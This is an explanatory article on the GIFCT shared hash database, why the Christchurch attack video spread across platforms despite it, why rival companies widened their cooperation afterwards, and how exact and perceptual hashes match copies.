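# How technology platforms pooled terrorist-content detection after the Christchurch attack, and what it shows about cooperation between AI developers

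## What were platforms already sharing, and why did it not stop the Christchurch video?

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 as an industry body through which competing companies help one another find terrorist material on their services. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of images and videos that a member company has already identified as terrorist content. When one company finds a propaganda video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and the others can check their own users' uploads for the same video.

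On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Copies spread to YouTube, Twitter, Reddit and other services faster than the companies could take them down. The companies' shared database had already been running for about two years. Over the months and years after the attack, they widened what the database covered, agreed on a joint procedure for such emergencies and turned GIFCT into an independent organisation.

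The episode is also relevant to the companies that build advanced AI systems, which are rivals too. GIFCT may be the software industry's closest precedent for safety work that rivals do together at some sacrifice to themselves. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what the platforms had in place on the day of the attack.

### What a hash is

A hash is a short string of bits that a program computes from a file. The program always computes the same hash for the same file, and almost always computes different hashes for different files. Two companies can therefore check whether they hold the same video by comparing hashes, without sharing the video.

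In *Testimony of Monika Bickert*, given to a US congressional committee on Facebook's behalf, Bickert (2019) compared the string to a fingerprint. A fingerprint from a crime scene identifies someone only if the police already have that person's prints on file. Similarly, a hash lets a platform recognise a video only after somebody has found and judged it.

Suppose a moderator at YouTube removes a recruitment video for a terrorist group. YouTube computes the video's hash and adds it to the database. Facebook computes hashes for the videos its users upload and compares them with those in the database. If one matches, the upload is very probably the video YouTube removed, and Facebook can decide what to do about it. YouTube does not send Facebook the video or reveal who posted it, and because Facebook does the comparing, YouTube learns nothing about Facebook's users.

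Sharing hashes avoids several problems that would otherwise keep rivals from cooperating. Handing user records to a competitor would raise privacy problems, and passing terrorist videos between firms would create more copies of the material they all want removed. In the joint statement that announced the database, published on Google's site as *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, the four companies promised to share no personally identifiable information. They also kept their editorial independence. Each would choose which hashes to contribute, check matches against its own definition of terrorist content, and handle its own appeals. Platforms could therefore use the same list without first agreeing on a definition.

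The companies also said that a match would not lead to automatic removal. The database itself would not trigger removals, but members could still automate their own responses. A year later, Google's *Update on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* described members using the hashes, in some cases, to block content before it appeared.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so trimming one second from a video would prevent a match. For images and video, platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which give similar values to files that look or sound alike. Perceptual hashes tolerate some alteration, but a heavily changed copy can still go undetected.

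### How rivals came to share hashes

Before 2019, the pressure on the companies was mainly about the Islamic State, which EU officials call Daesh and the companies call ISIS. The group was losing ground in Syria by 2016, and Avramopoulos (2016), then the EU's commissioner for home affairs, argued in *Remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the press conference* that its fight was moving online. The European Commission had already launched the EU Internet Forum in December 2015 to bring together interior ministers and the large internet companies.

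The Council of the European Union's *EU Internet Forum* (2016), a note to national delegations dated 8 November, sets out what governments wanted from the forum. At a preparatory meeting in October, some member states had asked the industry to be more proactive. They wanted automated tools that would identify terrorist material without waiting for someone to refer it, because Daesh was putting out so much so quickly. The officials planned to launch a "Joint Referrals Platform with industry" at a ministerial meeting on 8 December. They also asked delegations whether there was a pressing need for legislation, given how often companies already complied with requests.

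Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the shared database on 5 December, three days before the ministers met. RFE/RL's *Social-Media Giants Team Up To Curb Terrorist Content* (2016) gives that date and adds that Facebook would host the database. The companies gave efficiency as their reason. The timing suggests that they also wanted something to show the ministers in Brussels, where legislation had been raised as a possibility, although the Council's question about it was mild and the note contained no threat.

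At the meeting, the companies presented the project, and the commissioner described its purpose as making sure that "terrorist content taken offline stays offline". The European Commission's press release of that day, *EU Internet Forum*, reported that a unit at the EU police agency Europol had referred nearly 20,000 pieces of terrorist content to more than 50 platforms in its first 18 months. One company's removals were not enough, because a video deleted from one platform could reappear on any of the others. The hash database was a tool against such reappearances, and it suited the way propaganda videos spread. Studios produced a finished video, supporters uploaded it again and again, and the first platform to catch it could spare the others the search.

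Participation was uneven at the start. Twitter told the Brussels meeting that it would share image hashes manually and only occasionally. It preferred its own methods, including spam-fighting tools, and said it had suspended more than 360,000 accounts since mid-2015 for making violent threats and promoting terrorism.

The database began operating in the spring of 2017, according to Google. On 26 June, the four companies announced GIFCT in a joint statement posted on their sites (Microsoft, 2017). They said the new forum grew out of the EU Internet Forum, the existing hash database, talks with the British and other governments, and the conclusions of recent G7 and European Council meetings. The European Council had called on the industry in June to develop better automatic detection, according to *Wednesday 6 December 2017* (2017), a background notice for a later session of the EU forum. Britain's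 home secretary welcomed GIFCT on the day it was announced (Home Office, *Breaking news*, 2017).

At this stage, GIFCT was a framework for cooperation among four firms. They planned to improve the database, share machine-learning techniques for detecting content, and define standard ways of reporting removals. They would also commission research, help smaller companies and support campaigns against extremist messages. Their list of plans did not include a joint procedure for responding to an attack in progress.

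By December 2017 the database held more than 40,000 hashes, and seven more services had joined: Ask.fm, Cloudinary, Instagram, Justpaste.it, LinkedIn, Oath and Snap. Its size just before the attack is less certain. On 26 June 2019, three months after the attack, two founding members gave the same congressional committee different figures. Testifying for Twitter, Pickles (2019) reported more than 100,000 hashes in *Written Testimony of Nick Pickles*, while Bickert reported hashes for more than 200,000 visually distinct images or videos, shared among 15 companies. Neither explained how they had counted. Because both totals postdate the attack, they may include material from it.

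Twitter began a second, simpler exchange in about the middle of 2018. People promoting terrorism on Twitter often posted links to files stored elsewhere, because Twitter accepted only photos and short videos. When Twitter removed such a post, it alerted the company that hosted the file. The exchange was still a pilot at the time of the attack. By June 2019 it covered 12 companies and more than 14,000 links.

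### 15 March 2019

New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack established the sequence of events almost to the minute. Facebook gave the figures on viewing and reporting in two posts that month. The more detailed post is *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by its vice-president for product management (Rosen, 2019). The last time in the table is the Royal Commission's starting time plus the 29-minute interval Rosen gives.

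| New Zealand time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.26 pm | The attacker posts links on Facebook to copies of his manifesto on seven file-sharing sites |
| 1.28 pm | He posts an anonymous message on 8chan, a discussion board popular with white supremacists, pointing readers to his Facebook page |
| 1.32 pm | He emails 34 recipients, among them the prime minister's office and media organisations |
| 1.33 pm | He begins a Facebook Live broadcast from a camera on his helmet |
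| 1.40 pm | He opens fire at Masjid an-Nur |
| 1.41 pm | Police receive the first emergency call from the scene |
| 1.51 pm | The broadcast stops while he is driving to the second mosque |
| 1.52 pm | He arrives at the Linwood Islamic Centre and attacks it |
| About 2.02 pm | A user reports the video to Facebook for the first time |

Fifty-one people died of gunshot wounds, and another 40 were shot but survived. The death toll in early news reports was 49 or 50. The broadcast lasted about 17 minutes and did not include the attack at Linwood, although the camera kept recording.

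Facebook counted fewer than 200 views of the video during the live broadcast and about 4,000 in total before it removed the original. No viewer reported the video during the broadcast. RNZ's *4000 people watched Facebook video before anyone reported it* (2019) wrongly treats the total before removal as the number of views before the first report.

Sources disagree about when Facebook removed the original video. Facebook's deputy general counsel, Sonderby (2019), wrote in *Update on New Zealand* that the company took it down "within minutes" of hearing from the police, but gave no clock time. A timeline by the German broadcaster DW puts the removal at 1.57 pm. Facebook, however, said the first user report on the original came in at about 2.02 pm, and users cannot normally report a video that has been removed. The Register's *New Zealand cops cuff alleged jackasses who shared mosque murder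 video* (2019) puts the removal about an hour after the broadcast. On the first day, Facebook said that police had alerted it "shortly after the livestream commenced", according to a Reuters report that Prothom Alo published as *How gunman aired his killings on Facebook*. The police had asked the company to withhold some details, which may be why nobody has reconciled these accounts. The original probably stayed up for at least half an hour after the broadcast began.

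Before anyone alerted Facebook to the video, an 8chan user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Rosen believed that the wider circulation began there, because many later copies showed traces of the same screen recording, such as the browser's bookmarks toolbar.

In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them, or about four in five, at upload, before any user could see them. It took down the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared. The true share blocked was lower by an unknown amount, because Facebook could not count the copies it never found. Facebook also did not say how many people watched the 300,000 copies that got through. The figure of 4,000 views covers only the original video.

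YouTube gave rougher numbers. In 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019), a spokesperson said the company had removed tens of thousands of videos and closed hundreds of accounts set up to promote or glorify the gunman. Copies had at times arrived as fast as one every second. YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the US broadcaster NPR that this happened in the first few hours (transcript published by NPR member station KETR, 2019). Facebook's total averages about 17 a second over the whole day.

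In response, YouTube stopped letting users sort or filter search results by upload date and steered searches about the attack towards established news sources. Usually, its software flagged suspicious videos and human moderators decided whether to remove them. Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019), citing a *Washington Post* interview with Mohan, reported that the company now let the software remove videos by itself. Mohan acknowledged that the software also removed harmless videos.

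Twitter gave no count of copies in its testimony but did say who had spread the footage. By its analysis, 70 percent of the views on Twitter came from posts by verified accounts, which at the time belonged mostly to public figures and organisations whose identity Twitter had confirmed. They included media outlets and people condemning the attack. Pickles also described users who combined the footage with their own prayers, wanted to refute conspiracy theories about the attack, or regarded removal as censorship. Twitter removed the footage in all these cases.

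Reuters could still find copies on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, WhatsApp and Instagram up to ten hours after the attacks began. The Royal Commission described people coming across the video by accident when it started playing in their feeds, and wounded survivors watching it in hospital. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs warned the public the same day in *Sharing of Christchurch shooting video likely to be against the law* (2019). Within days the country's chief censor had made it an offence to possess or distribute the video, but sites based abroad continued to host it.

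### Why the video got through

The most basic reason is that a database of known videos cannot contain a video that someone is still filming. Facebook hashed the original only after taking it down, so until then any GIFCT member that searched the shared list for the Christchurch footage would have found nothing. During that delay, at least one person who wanted to spread the video put a copy on a site that Facebook did not control. Faster sharing between companies would have shortened the delay but not eliminated it, because some company would still have had to find the first copy.

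That left Facebook to detect the attack live, using its own systems rather than the shared database. Facebook ran software that looked for suicidal or harmful acts in live video, but it did not flag this broadcast. Rosen said such systems learn from many thousands of examples. Facebook had them for nudity and terrorist propaganda, but it had very few recordings of a mass shooting from the gunman's point of view. A detector sensitive enough to catch one might also have flagged thousands of streams of people playing video games, which look similar, and reviewers could have missed the real attack among the false alarms.

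Facebook also relied on users to report harmful broadcasts, but nobody reported this one while it was live. Some of the few live viewers had presumably come from 8chan, where the attacker had asked for help spreading his material, and would not have wanted it taken down, but nobody has published a breakdown of the audience. The first report arrived 12 minutes after the stream ended. Facebook sped up its review of live videos for any kind of report, but it did so for recently live videos only when the report mentioned suicide. The first reports on this video gave other reasons, so Facebook handled them under its ordinary procedure.

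All of this is Facebook's own account, and the company had an interest in stressing how rare such events are, though they are in fact rare. Its narrow rule for recently live videos is harder to excuse, because Facebook could have chosen a different rule with the technology it had. Rosen said the company was re-examining the rule. A better one would have taken the original video down sooner, but it would not have stopped the broadcast, which had ended before the first report.

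Some people suggested a short delay on all live video, like the one television stations use. Rosen rejected the idea, saying that Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, far too many for anyone to watch during the delay. He added that a delay would also slow down user reports and any help sent in response. The first objection seems sound for a delay on all live video, but it is weaker against a delay for selected accounts, which he did not discuss.

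Once Facebook had a hash, its systems could block copies that looked like the original. They stopped 1.2 million uploads, which shows that matching worked on most of what people posted, but the remaining copies had changed too much to match. Rosen described a core group who kept re-editing the video to evade detection, and a much larger number of people who evaded it without meaning to. The larger group filmed a television or laptop with a phone, recorded their own screens, or shared a clip that someone else had recorded this way. Websites looking for traffic also cut the footage into new formats. Each of these steps changed the image, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants in total.

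Facebook tried to make up for this by matching sound, using a system it had been developing and still considered experimental. A video filmed off a screen at an angle may look quite different from the original but still have the same soundtrack. The company also banned the footage for any purpose, including short segments in news reports, so its reviewers did not have to judge each user's motive.

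Jihadist propaganda had rarely posed this problem. Its audience was a few thousand committed supporters, and as Rosen said, mainstream broadcasters did not show ISIS videos and ordinary people did not share them in large numbers. Copies therefore tended to stay close to the original, which made them easier to match by hash. The Christchurch video reached the general public as well, through television, news sites and the phones of people who were horrified by it. In the U.S. House of Representatives transcript of the same hearing, Twitter's representative said the video's distribution was "manifestly different" from that of material from ISIS and similar groups, and Twitter's figure for verified accounts supports him.

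In this phase, Facebook contributed the hashes of more than 800 variants to the shared database, together with links and an explanation of how it was enforcing its rules, so that other members did not have to find each variant themselves. Sonderby did not say how quickly Facebook added the hashes or how many copies they caught on other services. Without those two facts, nobody can tell how much the exchange achieved that weekend.

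The last weakness was the database's scope. The companies had built it under pressure over ISIS propaganda, and it originally covered only content related to organisations on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. That list covers all the UN's sanctions regimes, including the one against Al-Qaida and ISIS, but a white supremacist acting alone was not on it. Facebook's own tools had a similar focus. Bickert described machine-learning systems that looked for support for ISIS or Al-Qaida, and contracts with outside specialists who collected those groups' propaganda before it reached Facebook.

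A wider rule would not have put the Christchurch video into the database in advance, because the video did not yet exist, and the narrow rule did not stop the companies from sharing its hashes afterwards. Individual companies had also gone further than their joint project. Twitter had extended its rules in December 2017 to violent extremist groups of any cause, and Facebook was banning more than 200 white supremacist organisations at the time of the attack. But the companies lacked a common basis for acting together against this kind of terrorism, and a practised routine for doing so during an attack. Rosen came close to admitting this when he listed Facebook's next steps, which were to try sharing links systematically as well as hashes, work with the other members on a wider range of violent extremists, and improve their "ability to collaborate in a crisis".

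## Why did competitors agree to do more together after the attack?

Rosen had listed better collaboration in a crisis as one of Facebook's next steps. Two months after the attack, five companies jointly and publicly promised such collaboration, and by September the founders of GIFCT had decided to turn the forum into a separate organisation with its own staff. No law required either step, and both meant helping direct rivals.

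### What the companies agreed

The joint promise came with the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019. Seventeen governments and the European Commission backed it that day. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies, 17 govts support Christchurch Call* lists the company supporters as Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube, counting YouTube separately from its owner, Google. The United States, home to most of these companies, did not sign, though CNN (2019) reported that the Trump administration supported the Call's overall goals.

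In *The Christchurch Call to Action*, available in full from the French Foreign Ministry, the companies promised to stop users uploading terrorist content, to remove it immediately and permanently, and to enforce their published rules while giving users a way to appeal. They also promised to act immediately against the misuse of livestreaming, to publish regular figures on what they found and removed, and to review whether their algorithms steered people towards terrorist content. The wording on joint work was looser, with investment in GIFCT and larger shared databases of hashes and links given only as examples of what the companies might do. The Call set no deadlines or penalties.

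Outside groups were lukewarm about the Christchurch Call. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Response to the Christchurch Call* described it as largely vague and symbolic, but possibly worthwhile because it prompted companies to collaborate more. The digital-rights group Access Now complained that governments and companies had written the Call in private. Ardern had met civil society groups in Paris only a day before the release, according to the excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now highlights positive elements & shortcomings of Christchurch call* (2019).

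On the day of the launch, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter published nine steps of their own. The table follows the version in Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content*.

| Who acts | Step | What the companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | Terms of use | Ban terrorist and violent extremist content expressly |
| Each company alone | User reports | Offer a clear way to report it, with categories precise enough to set priorities |
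| Each company alone | Detection | Keep investing in digital fingerprints and AI tools |
| Each company alone | Livestreaming | Find suitable checks, such as vetting or rating the people who broadcast |
| Each company alone | Transparency | Publish regular reports on detection and removal |
| All together | Shared technology | Build common data sets and detection tools that small companies can use too |
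| All together | Crisis protocols | Agree with governments and NGOs on how to share information during an attack |
| All together | Education | Help the public understand such content and avoid spreading it |
| All together | Hate and bigotry | Support research and organisations that work against extremism |

As Wright (2019) pointed out, these steps were no more binding than the Call. Some addressed specific failures on 15 March, however. For example, the promise about reporting categories addressed Facebook's narrow rule for speeding up reports on recently live videos.

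On 23 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, GIFCT (2019) announced that it would become an independent organisation. An executive director would run it, with staff for technology, counterterrorism and operations. Governments, researchers and civil society groups would advise it through a committee with a non-governmental chair. GIFCT would be legally separate, but the industry would still control it. An Operating Board of company representatives would govern it, and Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft would fund it, according to the Reuters text in the World Economic Forum's *New watchdog funded by tech giants will fight against online extremism* (2019).

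Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp joined GIFCT at the same time. Only Amazon was a complete newcomer, since LinkedIn and WhatsApp were owned by existing members Microsoft and Facebook. GIFCT also presented its Content Incident Protocol, a procedure for coordinating members during an attack like the one in Christchurch. It later confirmed that it had registered as a nonprofit in the United States. By June 2020 its advisory committee included seven governments, the EU, a UN counter-terrorism body and twelve civil society organisations, according to political scientist Robert Gorwa's *The Politics of Platform Regulation* (2024).

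### Three explanations and what they predict

The companies may have believed that Facebook's failure had discredited them all. Journalists and politicians often talk about "Big Tech" rather than individual firms, so a company with a good record can still suffer from a rival's bad one. If concern for their shared reputation drove the cooperation, we would expect companies that played little part in the spread of the video to have pushed for joint action too, and the group to have favoured measures that the public could see.

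The companies may instead have wanted to prevent new laws, or at least to influence them. If so, cooperation would have grown when legislation looked likely, and the companies would have taken their proposals to lawmakers. They would have lost interest once the laws passed if they only wanted to avoid legislation, but they had reason to continue if they hoped to influence the next law or how officials enforced the last one.

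A more practical explanation is that no company could keep the video off its own service for long while others hosted copies. Someone who saved a copy from Facebook could post it on YouTube, and someone who found one on a file-sharing site could bring it back to Facebook. This would explain shared tools, help for smaller services and fast exchange of information in an emergency, but not advisory committees or UN announcements, since those don't help companies catch copies.

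### How far regulation explains it

Governments had already pressed these companies in 2016, when the companies were setting up the database. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar evelyn Douek (2020) recounts that in the middle of that year technology executives were still wary of a shared database of terrorist images, because people disagree far more about what counts as terrorism than about what counts as child abuse, for which the industry already shared hashes. Executives also feared that governments would ask to add images of their own. The companies had nevertheless announced the database by December.

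Outside pressure explains the timing of the reversal better than any technical need does, because little else changed in those six months. Copies had been moving between services all along, and sharing a hash was no easier in December than in June. Douek attributes the reversal to a turn in public opinion and to EU legislators, who threatened laws if companies did not adopt "voluntary" measures. Her wording is stronger than that of the Council, whose question about legislation in November 2016 was mild.

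Platforms already faced a much more concrete threat when the Christchurch attack happened. In September 2018, the European Commission had proposed a regulation that would require them to remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from a national authority, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover for systematic failures. The European Parliament voted on its version in April 2019, a month after the attack, and the EU adopted the final regulation in April 2021.

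The timing suggests that regulation was not the whole explanation. When the attack happened, the companies had known about the EU proposal for six months, but GIFCT still had no joint crisis procedure and no staff of its own. The proposal may have made the companies more willing to act, but they didn't act until the attack prompted them to.

The Australian government met Google, Facebook, Twitter and the large internet providers in Brisbane on 26 March. Gorwa reports that shortly before the meeting, a Microsoft employee sent Australian officials a draft blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and asked whether the tone was right. In the post, Smith proposed more industry work through GIFCT and a joint protocol for major events. The officials liked it so much that they discussed adding it to the briefing pack. This exchange is better evidence than most of the public statements, because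 in it a founding member of GIFCT offered voluntary cooperation to officials who were deciding what to demand.

Several industry representatives left Brisbane believing they had agreed to write a voluntary code with the government. The government instead drafted a criminal law over the following weekend. The Senate passed it late on 3 April, about two minutes after its introduction, and the House of Representatives passed it on 4 April, the last sitting day before an election. The Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material Act covers attackers' own recordings of acts such as murder, torture and terrorism. Companies commit an offence if they fail to remove such material "expeditiously", or fail to tell the federal police about material showing acts in Australia. Fines for failing to remove it can reach 10 million Australian dollars or 10 percent of annual global turnover, and the attorney-general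 stressed that executives could go to prison.

The companies' cooperation fits a desire to influence laws better than a hope of avoiding them, because it continued after laws were passed. After Australia passed its law, senior executives from Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon met New Zealand's negotiators in California in late April to work on the draft of the Call. Cooperation also continued after the EU adopted its regulation, and GIFCT's *About* now gives its membership as more than 35 platforms. A law can even strengthen the case for cooperation, since a company with one hour to remove a video has good reason to want the video's hash.

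However, it is hard to rule out that the companies wanted to influence legislation. Two weeks after the attack, an op-ed under Mark Zuckerberg's name called for more government guidance on harmful content. It could have been an attempt to steer legislation, an honest request for rules or a way of sharing the blame, and the companies' later behaviour is consistent with all three.

New Zealand had little power to force the platforms to cooperate. Paul Ash, the diplomat who led the country's work on the issue, told a journalist in 2019 that it could not speak softly and carry a big stick because "we don't have a big stick". Ardern began combatively, telling parliament that the platforms were "the publisher, not just the postman", but her officials then advised a voluntary, international approach. Ash later told Gorwa this was because New Zealand had long argued for a free and open internet and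 did not want to reverse itself, and because its officials doubted that such a small market could enforce its own rules.

France and the EU had more power, and New Zealand's partnership with France brought some of it to the talks. In May 2019 officials said that tougher mandatory rules would follow if the companies did not improve, according to the Information Professionals Association's *New Zealand Seeks Global Support for Tougher Measures on Online Violence*. Ardern was more conciliatory, telling CNN that the Call was "not just about regulation, but bringing companies to the table", as quoted in Dawn's *Ardern, Macron launch ‘Christchurch Call’ against online extremism*. The governments did not offer to hold back laws in return. According to New Zealand's notes on the draft, which Gorwa cites from a freedom of information release, the drafters wanted to keep every option open, from voluntary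 frameworks to binding law.

Government influence is clearest in GIFCT itself. After Paris, New Zealand's foreign ministry listed four priorities: reform of GIFCT, a shared crisis protocol, gaps in research, and the role of algorithms in drawing people to extreme content. Its negotiators then worked through the details of GIFCT's reorganisation with the companies over the summer. Gorwa concludes that GIFCT became a formal organisation at the behest of New Zealand and France. In its own history, GIFCT instead emphasises that its founding members saw a greater need for the industry to combine its capacity after the attack. Both accounts may be accurate, but Gorwa's is based on interviews and government papers, and it explains why the reorganised GIFCT included an advisory committee with seats for governments.

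The companies also influenced the outcome. GIFCT said in September that an "industry-led framework" was the best way to carry out the work, and a company representative told Gorwa that building up an existing body was easier than creating a new one. GIFCT became more open, as governments had wanted, but the industry kept control of its board.

### How far reputation explains it

Microsoft's Brad Smith was among the first executives to call for joint action, even though few people blamed his company for the spread of the footage. Microsoft had no video site like YouTube or Facebook, as the Bloomberg report in ITPro Today's *Microsoft's Smith Urges Talk of Tech's 'Legal Responsibilities'* (2019) noted. In Microsoft's *A tragedy that calls for more than words* (2019), published nine days after the attack, Smith wrote that competition was indispensable but that companies should act together when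 lives were at stake. He expected the public to judge the industry by "what it failed to stop", and warned companies that were not being criticized against staying silent.

This is what we would expect if the companies shared a reputational stake, and Smith said it at the time. But Microsoft was less detached than it first appears. It had helped found GIFCT and was due to take over the chair from Facebook in January 2020, and Smith acknowledged that a small number of people had used Microsoft's services to try to spread the video. He also called for a discussion of the industry's legal responsibilities, which would probably have affected Facebook and YouTube more than Microsoft. Sachdeva (2019), reporting on Smith's speech in Wellington the next day, described him as a "somewhat unlikely ally" of people who wanted more regulation, but Microsoft may have found regulation of the large video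 platforms quite acceptable.

YouTube and Twitter, which were also founders, had hosted the footage themselves, so they had their own failures to answer for. Their conduct therefore doesn't show whether Facebook's failure hurt them too.

Writing a year later, Douek thought that companies had reputational as well as regulatory reasons to cooperate. Companies that act together on a difficult question share the criticism that one acting alone would face. She noted that Facebook and Google representatives had presented GIFCT to a US Senate committee in September 2019 as evidence that their companies were becoming more responsible. In 2022, New_ Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* similarly criticized GIFCT membership as a convenient excuse, because companies could point to it as proof that they had met their responsibilities.

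Companies do not always respond to public criticism by working together, however. Douek gives the example of a manipulated video that made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. Facebook left it up and drew heavy criticism, while YouTube removed it and got public credit. A company can therefore benefit from a rival's embarrassment, at least when it can easily do better. After Christchurch, none of the big video platforms could credibly claim to have done much better than the others, which made cooperation more attractive.

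Executives also gave a simpler reason. In remarks at the UN published by Microsoft (2019), Smith said the industry had concluded that inaction would encourage others to commit such violence, because a killer could count on an audience. There is no reason to assume he was insincere, but wanting to prevent killings explains why a company would act more than why it would work with competitors. To work with them, it must also believe that it cannot do enough alone.

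### How far the movement of copies explains it

That belief was well founded, since the Christchurch video probably began to circulate more widely from a site that Facebook did not control. To address this problem, the companies promised tools that small services could use, and in August 2019 Facebook published its photo- and video-matching software for anyone to adopt. GIFCT had also run 11 workshops with Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed group that helps smaller platforms. A company would be unlikely to provide such help unless it expected to benefit, either through fewer copies being reposted on its own service or through a better public image.

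Footage of an attack in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 spread between platforms in the same way, but on a smaller scale. The gunman streamed the attack on Twitch, which Amazon owns. Five people watched live, and about 2,200 saw the recording in the 30 minutes before Twitch removed it, according to Tech Against Terrorism's account in VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response to the Halle terrorist*. Copies then spread to Telegram and to fringe sites such as 4chan and BitChute. Twitch shared the video's hash through GIFCT, which Amazon had joined only weeks earlier, giving rivals information they needed immediately to detect copies.

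Propaganda videos had been reappearing on one service after another for years before the attack, so this practical problem explains what the companies chose to share but not when they chose to do more. It also does not explain why GIFCT needed an advisory committee, a new legal form or a launch at the UN. Christchurch may have persuaded executives that the problem was worse than they had thought, because the footage reached ordinary users through so many routes. That would explain the timing, but no published record of the companies' internal discussions confirms it.

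The effects of reputation and regulation are harder to separate. The attack damaged the companies' standing and, at the same time, made lawmakers readier to act. Comparing it with the creation of the 2016 database does not help much, because the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels had also prompted reactions from both the public and the EU. Better evidence would be an attack that caused public outrage but no talk of legislation, or internal papers showing what executives feared most. Without either, it is reasonable to conclude that outside pressure made the companies do more in 2019, but not to say how much of it came from the public and how much from governments.

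### Why terrorist videos were easy to cooperate on

Outside pressure worked partly because the companies had little interest in keeping the content they were asked to remove. All the major platforms already banned footage like the Christchurch video. Few advertisers want to appear next to a massacre, so removing the footage lost the platforms almost no business. Australian officials noted in internal advice that Facebook and Google had commercial as well as political reasons to take it down. Ash recalled that "everyone wanted this content to come down", including industry and civil society, which would not have been true of hate speech.

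A company that removed the video also gave its competitors no real advantage. If Facebook deleted it and YouTube kept it, YouTube would gain some viewers, but mostly ones who would bring it criticism and legal trouble. Douek expected companies to avoid competing over matters outside their core business for this kind of reason, but she did not think cooperation was inevitable. The companies could have competed to build the best detection system and used it to win over users and regulators. A large firm with better technology might have preferred that, and the founders gave up that option when they shared their hashes and published their software.

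Companies gave up little else by sharing hashes. A hash describes a video that somebody outside the company made, and competitors can't learn from it how a platform ranks posts or sells advertising. GIFCT says nobody can reconstruct the image from it. Members still applied their own rules to matches, so a company could join without changing its rules.

The commitments on algorithms were more limited. Platforms rely on recommendation systems to hold people's attention and earn money, and they guard the details. In the Call, the companies promised to review whether their algorithms led users to terrorist content, but any reporting on this was not to compromise trade secrets. The passages on shared hashes contain no such exception. The companies' nine-step plan did not mention recommendation algorithms, and it left each company to set its own limits on livestreaming. New Zealand had included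 algorithms among its four priorities, alongside GIFCT reform and the crisis protocol. In September the companies presented a crisis protocol and a plan for the new GIFCT, but on algorithms GIFCT said only that it expected to set up a working group.

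## How does the shared database recognise a copy of a video?

The companies gave up little by sharing hashes, but sharing them helps only if one company's hash lets another recognise the same video after someone has resized it or saved it in a new format. The software that does this is fairly simple. On Facebook, it caught most copies of the Christchurch video at upload, and the way it works explains why it missed others.

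### From one company to another

Suppose a moderator at the video site Dailymotion finds and removes a recruitment video for a terrorist group. Dailymotion's software computes one or more hashes from the file. Staff check that the video fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the written rules on what members may add to the database. They then attach labels, and Dailymotion uploads these with the hashes. According to GIFCT's current description of the database, labels can cover the type of content, the terrorist group involved and the behaviour shown.

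Dropbox, which stores files for its users, is also a member. If its software finds that a new upload has the same hash, or a very similar one, Dropbox can delete the file, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. The database still does not trigger removals, according to GIFCT's transparency report for 2024. Dropbox can also record whether it agrees with Dailymotion's labels, to help the next company that finds a match.

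Because each member decides how to respond to a match, the same mistake can affect members differently. If Dailymotion accidentally hashed a harmless video, a company that reviews every match would lose a few minutes of a moderator's time, while one that blocks matches automatically would stop its users posting the video and might not notice the mistake.

Matching works only on services that have connected to the database. At the end of 2024, GIFCT had 33 members and listed 24 services and companies that had connected or were connecting. Some of the 24, such as Facebook and Instagram, have the same owner. GIFCT (2026) later reported 44 member companies.

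Two companies must also use the same algorithm, because hashes from different algorithms can't be compared. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, an older image-matching program, requires a licence, and Microsoft has largely restricted it to organisations that deal with child abuse material. Facebook's decision to publish its own algorithms in August 2019 was therefore important, because it let any small service compute hashes that could be compared with Facebook's. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explained that the company hashed the propaganda it removed in several ways, including with these algorithms, and shared the results through GIFCT.

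### Exact and perceptual hashes

The database accepts both perceptual hashes and the simpler exact (cryptographic) hashes. GIFCT currently gives MD5 and SHA-256 as examples of exact hashes, and PDQ and TMK as examples of perceptual ones. TMK is short for TMK+PDQF, the video algorithm that Facebook published alongside PDQ.

| Algorithm | What it is for | Size of one hash | When two hashes match |
|---|---|---|---|
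| MD5 | Any file | 128 bits | All bits are the same |
| SHA-256 | Any file | 256 bits | All bits are the same |
| PDQ | Images | 256 bits | At most 31 bits differ |
| TMK+PDQF | Videos | 258 kilobytes | Two similarity scores both exceed 0.7 |

SHA-256 and PDQ both produce 256-bit hashes, but changing one pixel of a picture changes about half the bits in its SHA-256 hash and probably none in its PDQ hash.

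Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, described the trade-off in terms of precision and recall in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all copies that the system finds. Suppose users upload 100 copies of a video, and the system reports 90 matches, of which 81 are copies. Its precision is 81 out of 90, or 90 percent, and its recall is 81 out of 100, or 81 percent. Exact hashes have almost perfect precision but low recall. Perceptual hashes find more copies but make more mistakes, and they take longer to compute and search.

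Each company can adjust this balance by choosing how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A company that blocks matches automatically has reason to set a strict threshold, while one that sends them to moderators can use a looser one.

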